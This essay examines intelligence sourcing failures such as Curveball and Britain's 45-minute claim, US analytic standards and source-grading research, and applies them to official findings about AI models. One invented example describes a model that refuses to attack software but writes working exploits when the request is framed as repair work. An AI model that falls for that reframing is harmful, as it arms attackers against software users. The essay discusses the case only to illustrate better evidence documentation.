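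In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used. CIA analysts set this aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. By that reasoning, a blocked path could not count as evidence against Curveball, even though a clear path would have supported him. When searches for the mobile plants found nothing, the analysts similarly concluded that Iraq had hidden them well.

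A more direct warning came in late September or early October 2002, around the time the estimate was going to press. A CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy", said he had had a nervous breakdown, and worried that he was "a fabricator", but said his service would officially deny all this. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had other good sources. The officers who distrusted Curveball did not know how much depended on him, unlike the analysts, who trusted him.

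The two groups debated Curveball's reliability at a meeting on 19 December. The CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons said that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans replied that the other source had confirmed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The analyst prevailed, and the official who had called the meeting wrote a summary that played down the doubts.

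His summary also listed as support the claim that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that "it works". Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later investigated that claim. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports his conclusion that nobody appeared to have built a mock-up or produced any agent, and that there had apparently only been drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a factory was possible.

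Powell and his staff then spent several days at CIA headquarters removing weak evidence from his speech to the UN Security Council, but nobody told them about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief said he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball could be a fabricator, and mentioned problems with the reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form. It also found that criticism of Curveball seemed to grow milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command.

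On 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech, the man who had met Curveball read a draft and objected by email. The deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war was "going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", but added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the doubts were honest. No warning went to Powell. The deputy head later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had been trying to calm a friend, that he knew about plans for war only from the newspapers, and that his superiors and the analysts had heard these concerns many times.

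### Four sources that amounted to one

Powell cited four human sources on the mobile factories. Four people telling the same story would normally be strong evidence, but three of them added very little:

- Another asylum seeker had supplied one report on the subject, in June 2001. He took it back in October 2003.
- A former Iraqi major had supplied one report, about mobile research laboratories and not production plants. He came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein.
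- Another source described fermenters on trucks and railway cars. American agencies never learned who had given him the information.

The major's case was the least excusable. He had passed a lie-detector test, but the Pentagon's intelligence service declared him a fabricator in May 2002. It did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning themselves. By July they were using the report again. A Pentagon official who knew about the warning attended two meetings on Powell's speech without realising that the major was one of the speech's sources.

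After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that at first looked like the factories Curveball had described. When interviewers showed him photographs, he said some of the components resembled those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began, and travel records showed he was abroad when the accident supposedly happened. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

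The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, analysts who argued that the CIA should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs. CIA investigators suspected that Curveball had lied to get asylum. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid al-Janabi, told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

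### The 45-minute claim in Britain

The British government relied on a weak source when it stated, in a dossier published on 24 September 2002, that Iraqi forces could have some of their banned weapons ready for use within 45 minutes of receiving an order. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had received the claim from a source with a good record, but he was quoting a new sub-source, and MI6 had cautioned that the sub-source had links to Iraqi opposition groups. The source's record was some evidence that he was repeating the claim accurately, but very little evidence that it was true.

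Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the official review, which was published on 14 July 2004. Symons (2004), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the review had found that postwar checks cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources and their reports, including the reporting behind the 45-minute claim. The review also found that a foreign intelligence service's reports about Iraqi production of biological agent were "seriously flawed". Those reports almost certainly came from Curveball, so Britain and the United States had been relying on the same man when they seemed to agree.

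The dossier also omitted what the 45 minutes referred to. Analysts believed it meant battlefield weapons that troops could bring forward from nearby stores, but some newspapers presented it as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. Readers would have been misled even if the original report had been accurate. According to PBS (2004), Butler concluded that the claim should not have appeared in that form, and that the dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had.

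### Soil from a factory in Khartoum

Physical evidence depends on the people who collect and test it, even though it looks more solid than an informant's word. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. Officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was soil that a CIA agent had secretly collected nearby. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, in the soil.

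The government did not release the soil for others to test, so outsiders had to trust the agent's account of where he had dug, the handling of the sample on its way out of Sudan, and the laboratory. Some chemists suggested that the test might have confused EMPTA with a similar pesticide. The factory's owner hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who collected samples from the ruins. Laboratories found no trace of EMPTA or its breakdown products in them. But he took his samples months later, after an explosion, so his results weaken the finding but do not disprove it.

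Even if the soil test was correct, finding EMPTA near a factory does not show that the factory made it, who owned the factory, or what the owners planned. Al-Shifa was also a major producer of medicines for Sudan, which officials had not understood when they first defended the strike. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and his advisers still thought they had been right, citing the soil evidence, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

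### Yellow rain

A similar dispute began on 13 September 1981, when the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies had used poisons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which one American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce.

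The government argued that these poisons did not occur naturally in the region at such levels, but nobody had properly surveyed the region. To interpret the leaf, officials needed many control leaves from similar places where no one had reported an attack, and the laboratory needed to test the samples without knowing which were which. If the control leaves also contained the poisons, finding them on the original leaf would not show that an attack had taken place. Laboratories run by the US Army and by the British government later tested many more samples and could not confirm the original results.

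Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found that they were mostly pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues noticed that much of the pollen was hollow, as though something had digested it. They proposed that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight. In 1984 members of the team went to Thailand and were caught in such a shower. They published their explanation in *Scientific American* in 1985.

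The bees explain the spots very well, but not why people fell ill. Other weapons or disease may have harmed some of the refugees. A few researchers still think the allegation was at least partly right, and the US government has never withdrawn it. But the case Haig announced depended on the poison on the leaf having come from a weapon, and the later tests gave little reason to believe that it had.

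### A finding that two reviews judged differently

Investigators sometimes disagree about whether thin sourcing made a finding unsound. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They judged that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

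The Senate Intelligence Committee, which then had a Republican majority, examined the assessment and published its conclusions in April 2020. Members of both parties endorsed the assessment as coherent and well constructed. They found that the analysts had not been under political pressure, and that the difference in confidence between the agencies was reasonable and openly stated.

In July 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, released a review he had requested from the agency's analysts. The reviewers concluded that the judgment about Putin's aims had not deserved high confidence because its sourcing was too thin, though they did not reject the assessment as a whole. They also criticised the unusually close involvement of agency heads and the rushed schedule, which gave the main authors less than a week to write a draft.

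Both reviews could be largely right. The evidence may have made the judgment about Putin probable without justifying the highest confidence level, which is roughly what the NSA originally thought. The Senate's conclusion is somewhat more credible on the question of political pressure, because the Republican senators who endorsed the assessment had less to gain than Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee who was reopening a finding that Trump resented. That does not settle how many sources a "high confidence" judgment should have, and Putin's aims in 2016 cannot be checked by a physical search, as the claims about Iraqi weapons could.

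### Counting reports and counting origins

Circular reporting is dangerous because it looks like independent confirmation, which people are right to give weight to. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a factory exists, then gets a report that is four times as likely if the factory exists as if it does not. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A second report of the same quality from an independent source would raise the probability to 80%. If the second report goes back to the same informant, the probability should stay at 50%, however many agencies pass it on.

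Before the Iraq war, American analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person speaking several times or from several people. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the text of most CIA reports gave no way to know. Foreign services shared reports without naming their sources. The President's daily briefing made the problem worse, because several articles based on one source could look like a stream of new evidence. Many follow-up questions from a single policymaker could also lead to more articles on a topic, which made it seem more important to everyone else.

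Doubts about one finding can also disappear when another finding is built on it. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. His reports therefore raised confidence in a finding about chemical weapons, although he had offered no evidence about them. A reader who saw both findings might have thought that each supported the other.

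### Missing baselines and short deadlines

Satellite pictures need a control, as the samples in the yellow rain case did. The 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had probably added much of its chemical stockpile within the past year, largely because analysts saw trucks moving material at ammunition depots. But satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had increased. Much of the apparent rise in activity may have come from taking more pictures. The tanker trucks they took as a sign of chemical weapons could also have been there in case of fire.

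Powell's speech included another disputed baseline. He showed an image of a convoy at a vaccine institute two days before UN inspections resumed, and said this was something "we almost never see" there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that an imagery analyst reviewed older pictures and thought such activity was routine. A colleague who did his own review still found it unusual, and their agency kept that view. The first analyst said the agency had no procedure for independent review when analysts disagreed. Reports about a new AI model's behavior also need a baseline, because older models may behave the same way.

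The evidence against short deadlines is weaker. The US agencies had about three weeks to produce the 2002 estimate, instead of the usual several months, and they coordinated it in one long meeting. But the people who drafted it did not think the rush had changed its main judgments, and the Silberman-Robb Commission agreed. Doubts about Curveball had been in the files since 2000, and nobody had resolved them in two years. Extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to press the Germans for access or ask about the wall. Postponing a finding is unlikely to improve it unless the government also orders new checks.

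### What post-mortems cannot show

Investigators mostly study findings that have already gone wrong, so these cases can't show whether single-source findings are wrong more often than others. Suppose an agency makes 100 findings that each rest on one source, ten of which are wrong, and 100 that each rest on several sources, five of which are wrong. Investigators who examined all fifteen mistakes would find that two thirds rested on one source. They would find the same if the agency had made 400 single-source findings with ten mistakes, even though single-source findings would then be wrong only 2.5% of the time, half as often as the others. To tell the two situations apart, investigators would also need to count the findings that were right.

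Before the Iraq war, several individual sources correctly told American intelligence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Officers treated such reports as disinformation because they contradicted the prevailing view. A rule that simply discounted uncorroborated reports would have given officers another reason to ignore these accurate ones.

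Studying one kind of mistake can encourage the opposite one. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. Its nuclear programme had also been much further along than the agencies realised. In 2002, analysts were determined not to let Iraq fool them again, so they started to demand proof that the weapons did not exist. Officials who have just read about Curveball could make the reverse mistake and dismiss a true warning because it came from only one person.

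Knowing the outcome makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator would hardly mention Curveball's hangover if soldiers had found the factories he described, but now it seems like an obvious clue. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sensibly tried to disregard post-war discoveries until they had finished analysing the earlier evidence, but they could not forget that the weapons had never been found. The Silberman-Robb Commission also acknowledged the danger of hindsight. It accepted that even excellent analysts would probably not have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. They would more likely have said that Iraq probably had weapons and that the evidence was poor.

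Investigators also depend on witnesses with reputations to protect. The disagreement over who warned McLaughlin and Tenet may never be resolved, because it depends largely on memories of conversations. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts, and people may not notice such pressure or may not want to admit that they gave in to it. The Senate committee left the question of whether politicians' public statements had matched the intelligence to a later phase of its work.

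Analysts should not have used a report from a declared fabricator, and they should have told Powell that his four sources were mostly one man whom the CIA had never questioned. Using the report and failing to warn Powell would have been mistakes even if Iraq had had germ factories. It is much harder to estimate how much less often officials would be wrong if they avoided such mistakes. To find out, an agency would have to record every finding that rested on one source when it made it, and later check all of them, including those nobody had complained about.

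## Rules for documenting sources and reasoning

Colin Powell might have learned before his UN speech that his four sources were mostly one man if analysts had been required to describe those sources in writing. In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the US agencies. Its rules on written analysis are now in the U.S. Code under *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The director must assign someone to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all sources. That person may not help produce the reports.

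The Act also listed what reviewers should look for, including whether a report describes the reliability of its sources and separates intelligence from the analysts' own assumptions (quoted in Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these requirements into two directives in 2007 and replaced both with new versions in January 2015.

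### What the American directives require

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis. Reports must be objective, independent of politics, on time and based on all available information. They must also meet nine "tradecraft standards", which ODNI explains at length but which come down to this:

1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are.
2. Explain how uncertain the main judgments are, and why.
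3. Separate reported information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Consider other explanations.
5. Explain what the analysis means for the reader's decisions.
6. Put the main point first and argue for it clearly.
7. Explain whether the judgment has changed since the last report.
8. Make the most accurate judgment possible, and do not dodge hard ones.
9. Use charts and pictures where they help.

Under the third standard, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name any signs that would change their judgment.

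Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts document their sources. A source reference citation is an endnote that lets the reader find the document behind a claim. Analysts should cite the most original version they can use, which makes it harder to present three retellings of one report as three separate reports. A source descriptor is a short account of one source's quality, including its access, motives and possible bias. A source summary statement assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and identifies which matter most to the main judgments and which actually corroborate one another.

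ODNI requires the endnotes and descriptors but only "strongly" encourages the summary statement. This is an odd choice because the summary is the part most likely to show that a finding rests on one source. A hundred documents, each with its own endnote, can all rely on a single informant like Curveball.

Analysts who rely on a telephone call must keep a record of it for at least a year. They must also remove the sourcing information before releasing a report to the public, so a developer might not be able to tell from the published version where even a well-documented finding came from.

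The Commerce Department is not an intelligence agency, so neither directive governed its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both directives could have applied to a written NSA assessment, but officials have said only that they consulted the NSA before the order.

### Britain after the Butler review

British reformers focused more on checking sources before their reports reached analysts. Lord Butler found that MI6 had not properly applied or adequately staffed its own checks on human sources, and he urged its chief to fix this. He also wanted the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's most senior intelligence assessments, to state serious limitations in the intelligence next to its main judgments. The government later created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, who sets standards and oversees training for analysts across government.

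A source descriptor can contain only what somebody has found out about the source, so the American rules depend on checks like those Butler asked for. Under Directive 206, analysts take descriptors of secret sources from the original reports. The Pentagon's intelligence service never attached its fabricator warning to the Iraqi major's report, so an analyst who followed the directive exactly could have copied a descriptor with no warning in it. The rules are better at showing how much a finding depends on a source than at showing that the source is unreliable. For an AI model, the equivalent of MI6's check is to have someone else run the test.

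### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither directive appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, both were still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, under a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, also has no newer version of either. That is weak evidence that Directive 203 is unchanged, because the list omits earlier amendments to it.

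The most recent addition to Directive 206 dates from December 2024. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes it as guidance on publicly available information and quotes the official in charge calling it the first of several updates. Officials assessing an AI model would often need this guidance because much of their evidence would come from company reports and researchers' posts.

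U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about objectivity, separate training on Directive 203, and a yearly list for Congress of every report referred to ODNI's ombudsman, who handles complaints about analysis. It also ends the annual briefing to Congress on ODNI's own reviews of reports, so ODNI no longer has to brief members on the quality of reports that drew no complaints.

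In August 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), recommended a bill that would write Directive 203 into statute. The bill would change "should" to "shall" in the rule that reports describe the quality of their sources, and would bar agencies from issuing guidance that circumvents the standards. A future director could no longer weaken the standards by rewriting the directive, but would still control the detailed rules on sourcing.

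### One sentence rewritten

Suppose officials have drafted a finding that consists of one sentence: "The model enables serious cyberattacks." Rewritten to follow the two directives, and with invented facts, it might read:

> Customers can get this model to write attacks on business software by describing the request as repair work. This is unlikely to let them carry out serious attacks that they could not carry out with other tools. The agency has low confidence in the second judgment, because it relies on general benchmark scores and nobody has run the same requests on other models. One software company supplied the main evidence. Its researchers have a good record and tested the version on public sale on 3 March, but the company sells a competing model. Two other firms telephoned with the same warning, but both had heard it from the first company, so the agency does not count them as corroboration.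 The researchers gave the model 20 programs with published flaws. It refused to attack them, but when asked to repair them and test the repairs, it agreed and wrote working attacks on three. The agency's testers repeated those three requests ten times each and got a working attack in 24 of the 30 attempts. The agency assumes that the model would do worse on flaws nobody has published. If that is wrong, the model could be much more dangerous than this finding suggests. The model may have memorised published attacks and be unable to devise new ones, or it may be able to break into well-defended systems and the company's test was too easy to show it. The agency would think serious harm more likely if the model broke into fully updated software, or if the developer's logs showed criminals using the technique. It would think harm less likely if free models wrote the same attacks. In January the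 agency judged the model's safeguards adequate. It has changed its view because nobody had tried the repair wording then.

The original sentence and the rewritten finding give opposite impressions of the same evidence. "Enables" hid the lack of a comparison with other tools, and "serious" hid the fact that all 20 flaws were already public. The agency also had to commit to a judgment, because under the eighth standard, analysts should not avoid a difficult one for fear of being wrong. Writing that it "cannot rule out" serious attacks would have avoided that judgment, since the same is true of almost any capable model.

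A minister might still restrict the model, since "unlikely" on the directive's scale means a 20 to 45% chance. But the minister would know that the case came from one company and the most useful next step was to try the same requests on other models.

### Whether reviewers agree

Agencies score finished reports against the tradecraft standards, using a rating scale that ODNI developed. The scores are useful only if different reviewers give the same report similar marks. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this consistency with students in London. They measured agreement with a statistic that is close to 0 when marks depend mostly on who is marking, and 1 when reviewers agree perfectly.

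In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates read the scale and scored 27 reports on fictional intelligence problems, with three people assigned to each report. Agreement was only 0.294. In the second, 36 other postgraduates first practised in small groups for 45 minutes, and agreement rose to 0.612 on the ten reports that had three reviewers. The training probably helped, but the margins of error were too wide to establish by how much.

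In a larger study with firmer results, *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) recruited 15 people in Melbourne with experience of marking essays and trained them for two hours. Each then scored the same 64 reports over four days against eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one about changes from earlier reports.

| Reviewers whose marks are averaged | Agreement | Usual description |
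|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

With a single reviewer, nearly two thirds of the variation in marks did not come from differences between the reports. Marcoci and colleagues therefore advise agencies to use at least three reviewers. The figure for 15 reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because averaging cancels out individual quirks even when the instructions are vague. Dropping the standard on charts and pictures raised agreement among three reviewers to 0.759, almost as much as doubling their number.

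None of these reviewers worked in intelligence, and the fictional problems contained all the information needed to solve them. Professionals might agree more because they know the standards better, or less because real cases are messier.

The total score also depends on how much weight each standard gets. In the first London experiment, agreement fell to about zero when Marcoci and colleagues gave extra weight to evidence and reasoning. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asked whether agencies should calculate an overall score at all and noted that the document describing the scale does not appear to be public.

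Loose standards give more room to reviewers who have a political interest in the result. In an August 2025 fact sheet, ODNI said that then-director Tulsi Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft report on global trends and found that it violated tradecraft standards. ODNI accused the draft of pushing a partisan line that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape their work to a policy, so disagreement with the president's priorities can't count as a violation. The draft may have had real faults, but that disagreement isn't evidence of them. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, argue that ODNI has become less rigorous and less politically neutral. If so, a government that adopted similar standards for AI findings would need reviewers who did not answer to the officials making the finding.

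### Better paperwork and better conclusions

An agency can document a false finding well. The studies in London and Melbourne did not test whether reports with high marks reached more accurate conclusions. In practice, even the eighth standard, on accuracy, does not measure it. Reviewers grade judgments as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", and unconditioned judgments get the most marks in the Melbourne study. The 2002 estimate's flat statement that Iraq "has transportable facilities" for making germs would probably have scored well on that standard.

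Marcoci and colleagues summarise two historical assessments, by Marchio in 2014 and Gentry in 2015, as suggesting that the standards added nothing new to existing practice. Gentry also argued that most intelligence failures start with leaders and organisations, not analysts. The officials he interviewed generally liked the reforms, younger analysts most of all, but people's approval of their own agency's rules is weak evidence that the rules work.

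Good analysts probably followed most of these standards before 2004. This claim is less convincing for sourcing, since most CIA reports before the Iraq war gave readers no way to tell whether several reports came from the same person. A written rule can also be useful when it repeats what good analysts already do, because readers can then notice when an analyst has not followed it.

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, described the standards as a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the right process will be correct more often. Directive 203 also tells analysts to use techniques meant to reduce bias, but Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 such techniques that found credible research on only three, one of which had consistently worked. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*,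 suggest that current practices may be making analysis worse, though they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers could test whether well-documented findings are right more often by collecting old findings whose truth is now known and having reviewers who do not know the outcomes score the documentation. This test would be easier for AI models than for most intelligence subjects, because testers can often check a claimed capability within days if they still have the same version of the model.

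Documentation can be worth having even if it doesn't make the author more accurate, because it gives other people what they need to find mistakes. If Commerce had sent Anthropic the rewritten finding above, the company could have challenged the assumption about unpublished flaws or run the missing comparison. The claim "the model enables serious cyberattacks" doesn't include enough information to do either.

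### Box-ticking and delay

The Melbourne reviewers themselves complained of box-ticking. One thought the scale gave too much credit for adding headings and separating information "very blatantly and not very well". Another described a report that scored highly without answering the question. Reviewers also felt they had to penalise analysts who explained a probability badly more than those who did not explain it at all. Analysts who learn this could reasonably decide to explain less.

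Practitioners have similar worries. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece from May 2026, warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise" and compares the endnote rules to *The Chicago Manual of Style*. But it supports the principles and argues that agencies should extend them to AI tools by recording prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. In another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a practitioner calls the directive's scale of probability words "restrictive and cumbersome" and points out that analysts often do their best work in a quick email or phone call.

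These are good reasons to keep the required paperwork short. They count less against the source summary statement, which can be a few sentences long. Officials would need to say who made the original report, what that person or company tested, whether anyone else has repeated the test, and whether the other warnings trace back to the same source. This probably takes minutes if they know the answers, though that estimate rests only on common sense. If they don't know, finding out will take longer, but it is still useful to tell a minister "we do not know whether anyone has repeated this."

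A summary statement can also become a formality. "Our sources are generally reliable," for example, tells the reader nothing. A specific question, such as how many people or companies observed the problem firsthand, is harder to answer vaguely, and later investigators could check whether the answer was true.

Directive 206 already allows for emergencies. If analysts cannot include full sourcing in time, they may send the report without it and reissue it with the sourcing as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. That removes most of the objection about delay, but 30 days is too long for a recall. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so officials could have met that deadline while producing their sources only after the order had ended.

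## Experiments on grading sources and stating confidence

Officials who have only minutes to describe a source could use a standard grade. Armies and police forces have long graded informants' reports with letters and numbers, and US intelligence agencies have an official list of words for stating how probable something is. These grades and words are useful only if readers understand them as the writer intended. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s and found that readers often interpret them differently.

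### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the best-known grading scheme during the Second World War. People call it the Admiralty code or the NATO system, and NATO still uses it. The grader gives each report a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility:

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other, independent sources |
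| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts | 2 | Probably true: fits what is known, but unconfirmed |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts | 3 | Possibly true: fits part of what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but nothing supports it |
| E | Unreliable: a record of bad information | 5 | Improbable: conflicts with what is known |
| F | Cannot be judged: no record | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

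F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. A grader would use them, for example, when a stranger emails a ministry about a jailbreak that nobody else has tried.

Graders are supposed to choose the letter, which rates the source's reliability, separately from the number, which rates the claim's credibility. Britain's 45-minute claim about Iraqi weapons, for example, came from a source with a good record who was quoting a new source. If a grader had improved the number because of that record, a weak claim would have looked strong, and a reader who saw a good letter beside a good number would have counted the record twice.

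The numbers also mix two ideas, whether other sources have reported something ("confirmed by other sources") and how likely it is to be true ("probably true"). Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what should happen when several sources agree on something highly improbable. Conversely, a true discovery cannot be rated 1 until somebody else makes it too.

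The US Army's manual at the time told graders to judge the number in light of all other available information. An analyst who receives the grade may then combine it with the same information, counting that information twice.

### What officers did with the grades

In 1968 the US Army researchers Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades on reports from a field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87% had matched pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were graded B2.

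Some matching is natural, because good sources give true reports more often. But a grade that appears on three quarters of reports hardly helps a reader tell them apart. The officers may have had mostly decent sources with plausible information, or they may have treated B2 as the safe answer.

Baker and Mace then asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports for which the school had its own solutions. The officers' numbers differed from the school's about half the time, and their letters differed much less often. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to guide them to the right grade, did not help.

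Samet studied how people read the grades. He recruited 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course and tested them twice, two weeks apart. In one task, each captain saw the grades of two reports, one saying the enemy would attack camp X and the other camp Y. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains made 100 such choices and favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

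The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each grade was true. Downgrading the number by one step changed their estimates about as much as downgrading the letter by two. On average, they gave a probability of about 75% to an E1 report, which came from an unreliable source but was confirmed by others. They gave about 38% to an A5 report, which was improbable but came from a completely reliable source.

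In another task, the captains had to guess a report's missing number from its letter, or the reverse. Ten treated the two as unrelated, as the manual required. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number. That expectation is reasonable, and is a mistake only if a grader relies on it instead of checking the report. But 24 of the 37 said they could not judge the two independently, so many of them probably would have relied on it.

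The captains ranked the grades in nearly the same order but disagreed widely about what they meant. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, and others 80%. "Possibly true" had the same spread. An official who reads that a report is C3 learns that it is better than a D4, but not whether the grader thought it more likely true than false. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice between two reports also did not clearly match the probabilities that captain had given them.

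Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so these results may understate the problem. The captains saw only grades, whereas a real reader would usually have the report itself and could form a separate opinion.

Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number for how likely the report is to be true. Readers would find that clearer, but it would hide whether the doubt is about the source or the claim. Officials need to know this to decide whether to look for another source or test the claim.

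### When the letter and number conflict

Separate grades are most useful when they conflict, as in A5 or E1, so a reader's inability to handle such grades would be a serious weakness. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, using two small experiments with 57 intelligence analysts in total. The analysts used a report's grade to estimate how likely the report was to be accurate, and answered some questions twice. Their two answers were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted.

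Researchers later repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, and concluded that the scoring method had probably produced this result. That method tended to give smaller errors to answers near 0 or 100%, where answers about grades such as A1 and E5 usually fall. With a different method, people were most consistent on partly mismatched grades such as A3, and the 2023 data showed the same pattern. But the new method slightly penalises extreme answers, so it may have its own bias. When the researchers compared only grades that people place near the middle of the scale, the matched grade did better in one of two tests. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make readers less consistent.

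The later experiments did show that the wording of the question matters. Analysts rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the information was, but E1 above A5 when asked how likely it was to be accurate. A minister who asks an analyst whether a report can be trusted may therefore get a different answer from one who asks the same analyst whether it is true. Members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but rated the two about equally for accuracy.

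The analysts performed much like the public overall, although 62% of them already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. Knowing the scales doesn't seem to make people read them very differently.

*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that rigid grading methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". It proposes flexible guidelines suited to the context, including questions that analysts should routinely ask themselves. The experiments support the criticism of rigid methods fairly well, because a grade such as B2 looks like a measurement but is often given out of habit. The experiments do not show that guidelines would work better, and the flow chart that failed in the Army study was also a list of questions.

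British police have simplified their own scheme. They used to sort sources into five grades and now use three: reliable, untested and not reliable. For the information, they mostly record how the source knows it:

- The source knows it directly.
- The source knows it indirectly, and something else corroborates it.
- The source knows it indirectly, with no corroboration.
- Nobody knows how the source came by it.
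- The officer suspects it is false.

A separate code covers who may see the report. Officers no longer have to decide whether a source is "mostly" or only "sometimes" reliable, and a colleague can check whether the source saw something firsthand. Officers should therefore agree on grades more often, though a source with direct knowledge can still lie.

### Words for probability

Analysts who have graded their reports still have to tell a reader how likely the conclusion is. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues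 who had agreed to the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent wanted to tie each phrase to a range of numbers, but did not win over his colleagues. The US agencies now have such a table in Directive 203:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
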